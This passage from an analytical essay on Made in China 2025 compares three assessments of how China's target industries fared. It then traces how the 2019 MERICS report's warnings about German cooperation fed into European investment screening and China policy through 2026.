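New energy vehicles are the clearest success. Mischer reports that Chinese brands reached the updated Roadmap's target of 90 percent of the home market in the first half of 2024. Blaugher and Gordon estimate the brands' share at about 91 percent for the whole year, but compare it only with the original target of 80 percent. They calculated their figure from rounded worldwide sales, so it could be off by several points, but it is close to Mischer's.

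Chinese robot makers fell short of their target of 70 percent of the home market. Mischer puts their share at 48 percent in 2024, while Blaugher and Gordon give 51.6 percent for the first three quarters of that year. The sources differ more about the starting point. Blaugher and Gordon put the share at 18 percent in 2015, which means it almost tripled. Rhodium Group puts it at 29 percent that year, which would mean it less than doubled. Chinese makers have a larger share of units sold than of sales value, because they sell mostly cheaper models. China has one company among the world's top five robot makers, as planned, but only because the Chinese group Midea bought the German robot maker Kuka in 2016.

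The worst shortfall appears to be in semiconductors. The Roadmap projected that Chinese suppliers would meet 50 percent of the country's demand by 2020, but they met only 16.6 percent. Blaugher and Gordon acknowledge in a footnote that the projection was not an explicit target, and they cite experts who considered its assumptions highly optimistic. Progress was faster in older types of chips, which go into cars and household appliances. China's share of world production capacity for these rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. That helps Chinese industry as a whole, but it does little for AI, which needs the most advanced chips.

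Results for whole industries depend even more on who assesses them. The table compares three assessments from 2025. Rhodium Group gave each industry up to four grades, for dependence on imports, dependence on foreign firms, global competitiveness and technological leadership.

| Industry | Blaugher and Gordon | Mischer | Rhodium Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| New energy vehicles | Most targets met | Strong | 4 mixed |
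| Electrical power equipment | Most targets met | Strong | 4 strong |
| Railway equipment | Speed target met, export target missed | Strong | 4 strong |
| Ships and marine equipment | Most targets met | Moderate | 1 strong, 3 mixed |
| Biomedicine and medical devices | Most targets met | Moderate | 2 mixed, 2 weak |
| Information technology | Chip targets missed | Moderate | 4 mixed |
| Farm machinery | Most targets missed | Moderate | 2 strong, 2 mixed |
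| New materials | Unclear | Moderate | 1 mixed, 2 weak |
| Machine tools and robots | Most targets missed | Limited | 3 mixed, 1 weak |
| Aerospace | Space targets mostly met, aircraft targets missed | Limited | 1 mixed, 3 weak |

Blaugher and Gordon are more positive than Mischer about shipbuilding and biomedicine, although the three hardly disagree about the facts. In shipbuilding, Blaugher and Gordon give weight to sales. China delivered 53 percent of the world's new tonnage in 2024, and five of the ten largest shipbuilders were Chinese. Mischer also mentions China's large share of new orders but rates the industry lower because it missed its target for Chinese-made ship equipment. Blaugher and Gordon call the results for such equipment "mixed" but still count the industry as a success.

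The assessment of biomedicine combines drugs and medical devices, which had very different results. Chinese companies met the targets for new drugs, with seven approvals in the United States since 2019 against a goal of five to ten approvals abroad, but missed the targets for medical devices. Hospitals were supposed to buy 70 percent of their high-value devices from Chinese suppliers, but the share for imaging equipment was only 26 percent in 2024. Biomedicine still passed overall because of good results for drugs and for internationally known brands. Mischer looks at what China still has to import, and by that measure both branches remain dependent on foreign suppliers.

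Mischer's approach is closer to what Beijing wants now, since self-reliance has become its main goal. Blaugher and Gordon's is better for judging whether China met its 2015 targets, but their headline finding that it succeeded in "half" of the sectors is generous. They split aerospace into aviation and space and separate machine tools from robots, so they count five successes in twelve sectors.

All three assessments partly fit the two-speed account. China did very well in electric vehicles and poorly in passenger jets and high-end machine tools, where its share of the home market was only about 16 percent in 2022. But China is also strong in trains, ships and power equipment, which are old industries, and it still lags in new materials, a new field.

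An industry's age therefore matters less than how hard its know-how is to obtain. Blaugher and Gordon point out that foreign train makers handed over their technology in return for access to the Chinese market, while a few companies kept tight control of the technology for jet engines and advanced chips. China also did better where companies could improve a product step by step on the factory floor than where they needed basic research. Zenglein and Holzmann anticipated this pattern better with their "House of Cards" figure, which has a weak bottom layer, than with their distinction between old and new fields.

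### AI and robots since 2025

AI is now a much larger part of Chinese industrial policy than it was in 2015. In August 2025 the State Council published *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus", which promotes AI in almost every industry and area of society. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, the goal is for adoption of applications such as AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These figures mean little without a definition of adoption, which could include anything from occasional chatbot use to a fully automated warehouse.

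A separate policy covers manufacturing. In the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the government promises to select 1,000 companies as examples for others and to build a world-leading open-source ecosystem. It also wants manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models, and every branch of industry to have specialised models. Webull's *Eight departments* gives 2027 as the deadline and adds goals of 100 industrial datasets and 500 typical uses.

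This is the old smart manufacturing programme with newer technology, and it has the same weak point. Another goal for 2027 is a "secure and reliable supply" of key AI technologies, which implies that China does not yet have one. In late 2026 the strongest AI models are American, some months ahead of China's, although the best models that anyone can download are Chinese. Rhodium Group's 2025 reference to China's "leadership in artificial intelligence" is therefore too strong as a description of Chinese models.

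Chips remain the main constraint. In November 2025, Blaugher and Gordon reported that many analysts considered China at least two years behind the leaders in chip-making. Chinese suppliers met only 16 percent of the country's demand for chip-making equipment in 2024. Mischer identifies the most important gap as extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Until China can build the machines that do this, it will struggle to produce large numbers of the chips that AI companies want most.

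Beijing is also trying to leapfrog in robotics. According to Blaugher and Gordon, government support is shifting from industrial robots to humanoid ones, which advances in electric-vehicle batteries are helping to make possible. China has a good base for this, with 41 percent of the world's installed industrial robots. But it still imports about half of its advanced robot sensors, 70 percent of the actuators that move a robot's joints and 90 percent of the ball screws that turn rotation into precise straight movement. Humanoid robots need many of the same parts, so switching to them will not by itself end China's dependence on foreign suppliers.

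## What the report told Europe and how Europe responded

Because China relied on imported parts and machines, it needed foreign companies to carry out Made in China 2025. Zenglein and Holzmann argue that Beijing treated these companies differently depending on what it still wanted from them, and that European companies that took part risked building up their own competitors.

### The grid of foreign partners

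Zenglein and Holzmann sort foreign companies on a grid by how important their industry is to China's strategy and how much of the industry's value chain has already moved to China. The value chain includes every step from research and components to the finished product and its sale.

| Group | Importance to China's strategy | Value chain already in China | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining chips | Low | Makes little difference | Carmakers |
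| Willing tech partners | High | Much of it | Consumer electronics |
| Hard-to-get tech targets | High | Little of it | Jet engine makers |

Beijing decided to drop its long-standing rule that foreign carmakers must have a Chinese joint-venture partner, and it could present the decision to foreign governments as a sign that it was opening its economy. Dropping the rule would have been a big concession ten years earlier, when China still depended on foreigners for good combustion engines. By 2019 Chinese companies were well placed in electric vehicles, so Beijing gave up little.

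In consumer electronics, foreign companies moved production to China voluntarily. At first the factories there only assembled products, but research and the production of key components followed. Beijing hoped to repeat this in other industries by offering state support and a huge market. As companies that accept the offer become more dependent on China, the government can put more pressure on them.

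It is harder for China to get technology from companies that keep their most valuable work at home, and Zenglein and Holzmann describe three approaches: "attract", "acquire" and "attack". China can attract a company by offering better terms. The chemical company BASF decided to build a 10-billion-dollar plant after China dropped a joint-venture requirement, and Rolls-Royce considered assembling jet engines in China to win a contract for the CR929 airliner. If a company will not move work to China, Chinese investors can try to acquire it or its technology. For the best-protected technology, China may resort to industrial espionage or hacking. Hiring away key staff, as Chinese companies did with Taiwanese chip experts, is a milder form of attack.

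The grid works better for technologies than for companies. BMW and Volkswagen count as bargaining chips because China no longer needed their petrol engines, but both had opened electric-vehicle research centres in China, as willing partners would. Dropping a joint-venture rule meant little to carmakers in 2019 but was enough to bring in BASF.

A joint study by MERICS and Rhodium Group found that 58 percent of the value of Chinese direct investment in Europe in 2018 went to the plan's core industries. This is the main evidence for the "acquire" claim. It shows which industries interested Chinese buyers, but not that the Chinese government directed their purchases. The ten industries cover much of advanced manufacturing, so a purely commercial purchase of a European machine builder would also count. Because the figure is a share, it also does not show whether total investment was rising.

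Zenglein and Holzmann expected Chinese companies to avoid stricter investment screening by licensing technology instead of buying the companies that own it. As evidence, they cited China's deficit in royalties and licence fees, which grew from 1.3 billion dollars in 2000 to 30.2 billion in 2018. But most of those years came before the stricter rules, so screening cannot explain much of the increase. Licence fees are also income for the foreign companies that own the technology.

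Evolving Made in China 2025 warned that the damage to European companies would be gradual. Chinese companies would sell good enough products at lower prices, first in China and then abroad. European companies would earn less, spend less on research and fall further behind. The report used solar power as a warning example, since seven of the ten largest panel makers were Chinese by 2019 and European production had nearly disappeared.

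### The case against Germany

*Evolving Made in China 2025* called Germany an "exemplary willing partner". Germany had signed more than 90 cooperation agreements with China since 2011, at regular meetings between the two governments. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published yearly lists of smart manufacturing pilot projects, in which Germany was the only country with its own category. More than 50 German organisations had taken part.

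Some of this work supported the Chinese plan by name. In December 2015, a Chinese-German industrial park opened in Shenyang to combine Made in China 2025 with Industry 4.0. From 2016, the German development agency GIZ ran a project for the German side to improve conditions for companies from both countries in the two programmes.

Zenglein and Holzmann were especially worried about research. They name three large German organisations outside the universities:

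- The Fraunhofer Society does applied research, and one of its institutes worked with a Chinese state laboratory for smart manufacturing systems.
- The Max Planck Society does basic research in fields such as chemistry, physics and biomedicine.
- The Helmholtz Association runs large research centres in fields such as aeronautics, transport and health. Xi Jinping had called its institutions models for China's national laboratories.

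All three did research with Chinese partners, as did technical universities such as Darmstadt and Karlsruhe. Zenglein and Holzmann write that many Germans "seem to neglect" the danger of losing know-how in fields that matter to German industry.

This is good evidence that cooperation was extensive and that the German government encouraged it, but weaker evidence of harm. An agreement may lead to a laboratory or to no research at all, and the chapter on Germany describes no case in which joint research helped a Chinese company overtake a German one. The concern about basic research is the hardest to assess, since scientists publish most of their results anyway.

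Many Germans saw the German and Chinese economies as complementary. Germany had advanced machinery and "hidden champions", small companies that lead the world in a narrow field, while China had money and customers. Zenglein and Holzmann accept that companies could profit from this. The first supplier in a new Chinese market could earn a great deal, and a survey by the EU Chamber of Commerce in China found that foreign companies took part in the plan most where China lacked know-how.

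The two sides mainly disagree about whose gains to count and over what period. A machine builder that turns down a Chinese order may lose it to a rival that supplies the technology anyway. Each company therefore has reason to accept, even if German industry as a whole ends up with a stronger competitor. Urging companies to be more careful does not solve this problem, which is a good reason for governments to set common limits.

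Events since 2019 have mostly supported the sceptics. In *Germany*, a chapter of a study by the European Think Tank Network on China, Wessling and Bartsch (2026) report that German hopes for mutual benefit from the plan "never really materialised". Chinese machinery sales to the EU rose from 20 billion euros in 2018 to 48.7 billion in 2025. German exports to China fell by 9.7 percent in 2025, while imports from China grew by 8.8 percent. Wessling also edited the 2019 report, so the assessment is not independent of it, but the trade figures come from German statisticians and the engineering federation VDMA.

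German industry lost about 120,000 jobs in 2025, though Wessling and Bartsch note that no reliable figures show how many were lost because of China. Germany still sells more machinery to China than it buys there. In a survey by the German Chamber of Commerce in China, 68 percent of companies favoured joint research and development with China. Know-how had gone from the German parent company to China in 63 percent of cases, and from China to the parent company in 40 percent. The survey probably makes cooperation look better than it was, because it covers companies that chose to be in China and leaves out those that Chinese competition had driven out of business.

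### Lessons from East Asia

Zenglein and Holzmann wanted Europe to learn from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on China far more than Europe did. In 2017 China bought 19 percent of Japan's exports, 24.9 percent of South Korea's and 27.7 percent of Taiwan's. It had also punished all three economically: Japan over disputed islands, South Korea over an American missile defence system, and Taiwan over the election of President Tsai Ing-wen.

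All the same, these governments had set limits. When China turned from a cheap place to produce into a major market and a competitor, they revised their policies. Their measures included:

- strict rules for foreign purchases of high-tech companies
- reviews of their own companies' high-tech investments in China
- prosecution of people who passed on trade secrets
- steps against the poaching of staff
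- incentives for companies to depend less on the Chinese market

Trade continued, from which Zenglein and Holzmann conclude that a country can protect its technology without a breakdown in economic relations.

The examples of Taiwan and Japan are fair evidence that Europe had a choice. They are less useful as a guide to what works, because *Evolving Made in China 2025* does not say which government took which measure or what effect it had. Chinese companies were still recruiting Taiwanese chip experts, so the protection was clearly incomplete. The report also notes that Taiwan had invested 26 times as much in China as China had in Taiwan, and that the ratio for Japan was 35. Restrictions on Chinese buyers partly explain these ratios, but so do the decades in which Taiwanese and Japanese companies built factories in China.

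### The recommendations of 2019 and 2016

The recommendations come in four groups:

- **Innovation in Europe.** Support applied research by companies, strengthen the single market and set European standards for new technologies, without copying Chinese state direction.
- **A common China policy.** Define red lines, prepare for the economic cost of defending them, create a body to coordinate Brussels and the member states, and work with East Asian and other like-minded countries.
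- **High-tech competition.** Use China's need for foreign technology as leverage, and depend less on China for critical goods such as rare earths and batteries.
- **Protection of know-how.** Keep a database of research agreements with China, decide which fields are open to cooperation, tighten export controls, and make publicly funded bodies report sensitive projects.

Zenglein and Holzmann did not want to cut ties altogether. They warned that leaving China's innovation system would weaken Europe's own ability to innovate.

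In 2016, Wübbeke and colleagues stressed investment screening and trade rules. The 2019 report covers both again and adds much more on research and Europe's own weaknesses. The reason, as the grid shows, is that screening can stop a takeover but not a licence, a joint laboratory or a carmaker's decision to move its development department to Shanghai.

### A debate already under way

European opinion had begun to change before the report came out. In January 2019 the Federation of German Industries (BDI), which represents more than 100,000 companies, published a paper on a "contest of economic systems" with China. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the BDI accused China of causing worldwide overcapacity in steel and predicted the same for robots and batteries. It made 54 policy demands. Such a warning was more surprising from the BDI than from a research institute because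 many BDI members earned money in China.

In March 2019 a paper by the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief described China as a partner, a competitor and a "systemic rival". The EU also adopted its first regulation on investment screening that month. In May the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, analysed Made in China 2025 in *China* (2019). Zenglein and Holzmann cite the March paper and want the EU to go further with its "nascent" strategy, so their report supported a policy shift that had already begun.

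MERICS promoted the report mainly as a criticism of Germany. In its press release of 2 July, it quoted the view that Germany was "too eager a supporter" of China's industrial strategy. It held a panel discussion in Berlin the same day, according to its *Past Events* listing.

The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle covered the report that day in *China's bumpy road to tech leadership* (Graupner, 2019). Graupner reported the criticism of Germany and named the three research organisations, but quoted no response from them. His only outside source was an economist at the asset manager DWS, who spoke about China's research spending.

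Graupner also treated a target as a forecast when he wrote that China seemed "well on its way" to its 90 percent target for new energy vehicles. Chinese brands did reach the target, but nothing in the 2019 report showed that they would.

In later research, the count of policy documents, which Rhodium Group reused, has had a longer life than the argument about Germany.

On 22 March 2021 the Chinese foreign ministry sanctioned MERICS, three other organisations and ten people in response to sanctions the EU had imposed the same day on Chinese officials over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The ministry accused its targets of harming China's sovereignty and interests and of maliciously spreading lies and disinformation. The announcement did not mention the 2019 report, and its timing suggests that the dispute over Xinjiang was the immediate cause.

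### What Europe has adopted

By late 2026 the EU had taken up many of the report's ideas, though it had other reasons to do so, including pandemic supply shortages and Chinese export controls. *EU* (Arcesati 2026), another chapter of the think tank network's study, describes a move from "largely unconditional openness" to economic security. The Commission set out this approach in a 2023 strategy and expanded on it in December 2025.

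Investment screening has advanced furthest. The Council adopted a new regulation on 8 June 2026, which applies from 17 January 2028, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026). Every member state will have to screen investments in sensitive fields, including those made by foreign owners through EU subsidiaries. Barth, Kemp and Coleman, of the law firm Linklaters, note that all 27 countries already had some form of screening. The bigger change is that investors in fields such as semiconductors and certain kinds of AI will need a government's approval before completing a deal. Each country still makes its own decision, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026), so governments may not act together against an unwanted buyer.

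Europe has made less progress in reducing its dependence on China. Zenglein and Holzmann had warned of Chinese export controls on rare earths and battery technology. In July 2025 Beijing restricted exports of several battery technologies. That autumn the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia from its Chinese parent company, and China blocked shipments from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Arcesati reports that European carmakers and suppliers had to cut or stop production, even though the chips were simple, older types that few people had considered important.

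In June 2026 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, promised a new instrument to diversify suppliers. *EU needs a 'dedicated instrument' to unwind China dependencies, trade chief says* (Bermingham, 2026) reports that the EU might force companies to diversify. In 2019, Zenglein and Holzmann had asked governments only to encourage companies to do so.

The report's advice to use China's technological dependence as leverage has become harder to act on. Europe still has strong positions in areas such as chip-making equipment, but Wessling and Bartsch write that China needs German high-tech products and expertise less than it did. German companies now look to China for new technology.

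In batteries, Europe and China have partly switched roles. The Chinese battery maker CATL has a plant in the German state of Thuringia, and some European governments want to make such investments conditional on technology transfer, as Beijing once did with foreign companies. The Commission proposed an Industrial Accelerator Act in March 2026, partly to set conditions for foreign investors in strategic sectors. But Arcesati notes that China's export controls cover much of the technology Europe wants.

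The EU now excludes Chinese organisations from important parts of Horizon Europe, its research funding programme. The German government agreed on a framework for research security in late 2025 and plans a national platform for it. Zenglein and Holzmann had wanted a duty to report sensitive projects, but Wessling and Bartsch do not mention one. Many scientists are reluctant to give up their Chinese partners. In a Max Planck Society survey, 55 percent of respondents called cooperation with China important or even essential for their research.

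The call for a common China policy has had the least success. In *Fragmented Europe*, the summary of the same study, Wessling and Bartsch (2026) find that most EU governments recognise the risks but still disagree about what to do. Spain, Ireland, Portugal, Hungary and Slovakia prioritise cooperation, while Lithuania is among the most alarmed.

German business is also divided. CEPA's *Is Germany Going to Walk Its Tough China Talk* contrasts large companies such as BASF and Siemens, which still make good profits in China, with smaller ones that are losing customers to subsidised Chinese rivals. In May 2026 Berlin was still resisting other EU members that wanted a harder line, according to Euronews' *Germany resists EU members' push for a tougher stance on China* (2026).

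By July this had begun to change. The EU's trade deficit with China reached 360 billion euros in 2025, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Europe had to address the imbalance because it hurt industry. France and Germany agreed to draw up a joint roadmap on China, and the European Council asked the Commission for options. Lamy, Köhler-Suzuki and do Prado (2026), in a policy paper for the Jacques Delors Institute, report that Volkswagen's chief executive now wanted duties on Chinese plug-in hybrids. Two years earlier, his company had opposed European duties on Chinese cars.

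Lamy and colleagues also illustrate how slowly the EU acts. In July 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into cheap Chinese duck meat, which will take seven or eight months to produce even provisional measures. The next day China suspended exports of helium, which European chipmakers need. Beijing blamed supply problems caused by the war in Iran, and the authors accept this may have been the real reason.

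In November 2026 the Commission was preparing a faster trade instrument. Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026) describes it as a way to protect the European market from a surge of cheap Chinese goods. Beijing threatened to retaliate. Zenglein and Holzmann had told Europe to prepare for this kind of economic cost.
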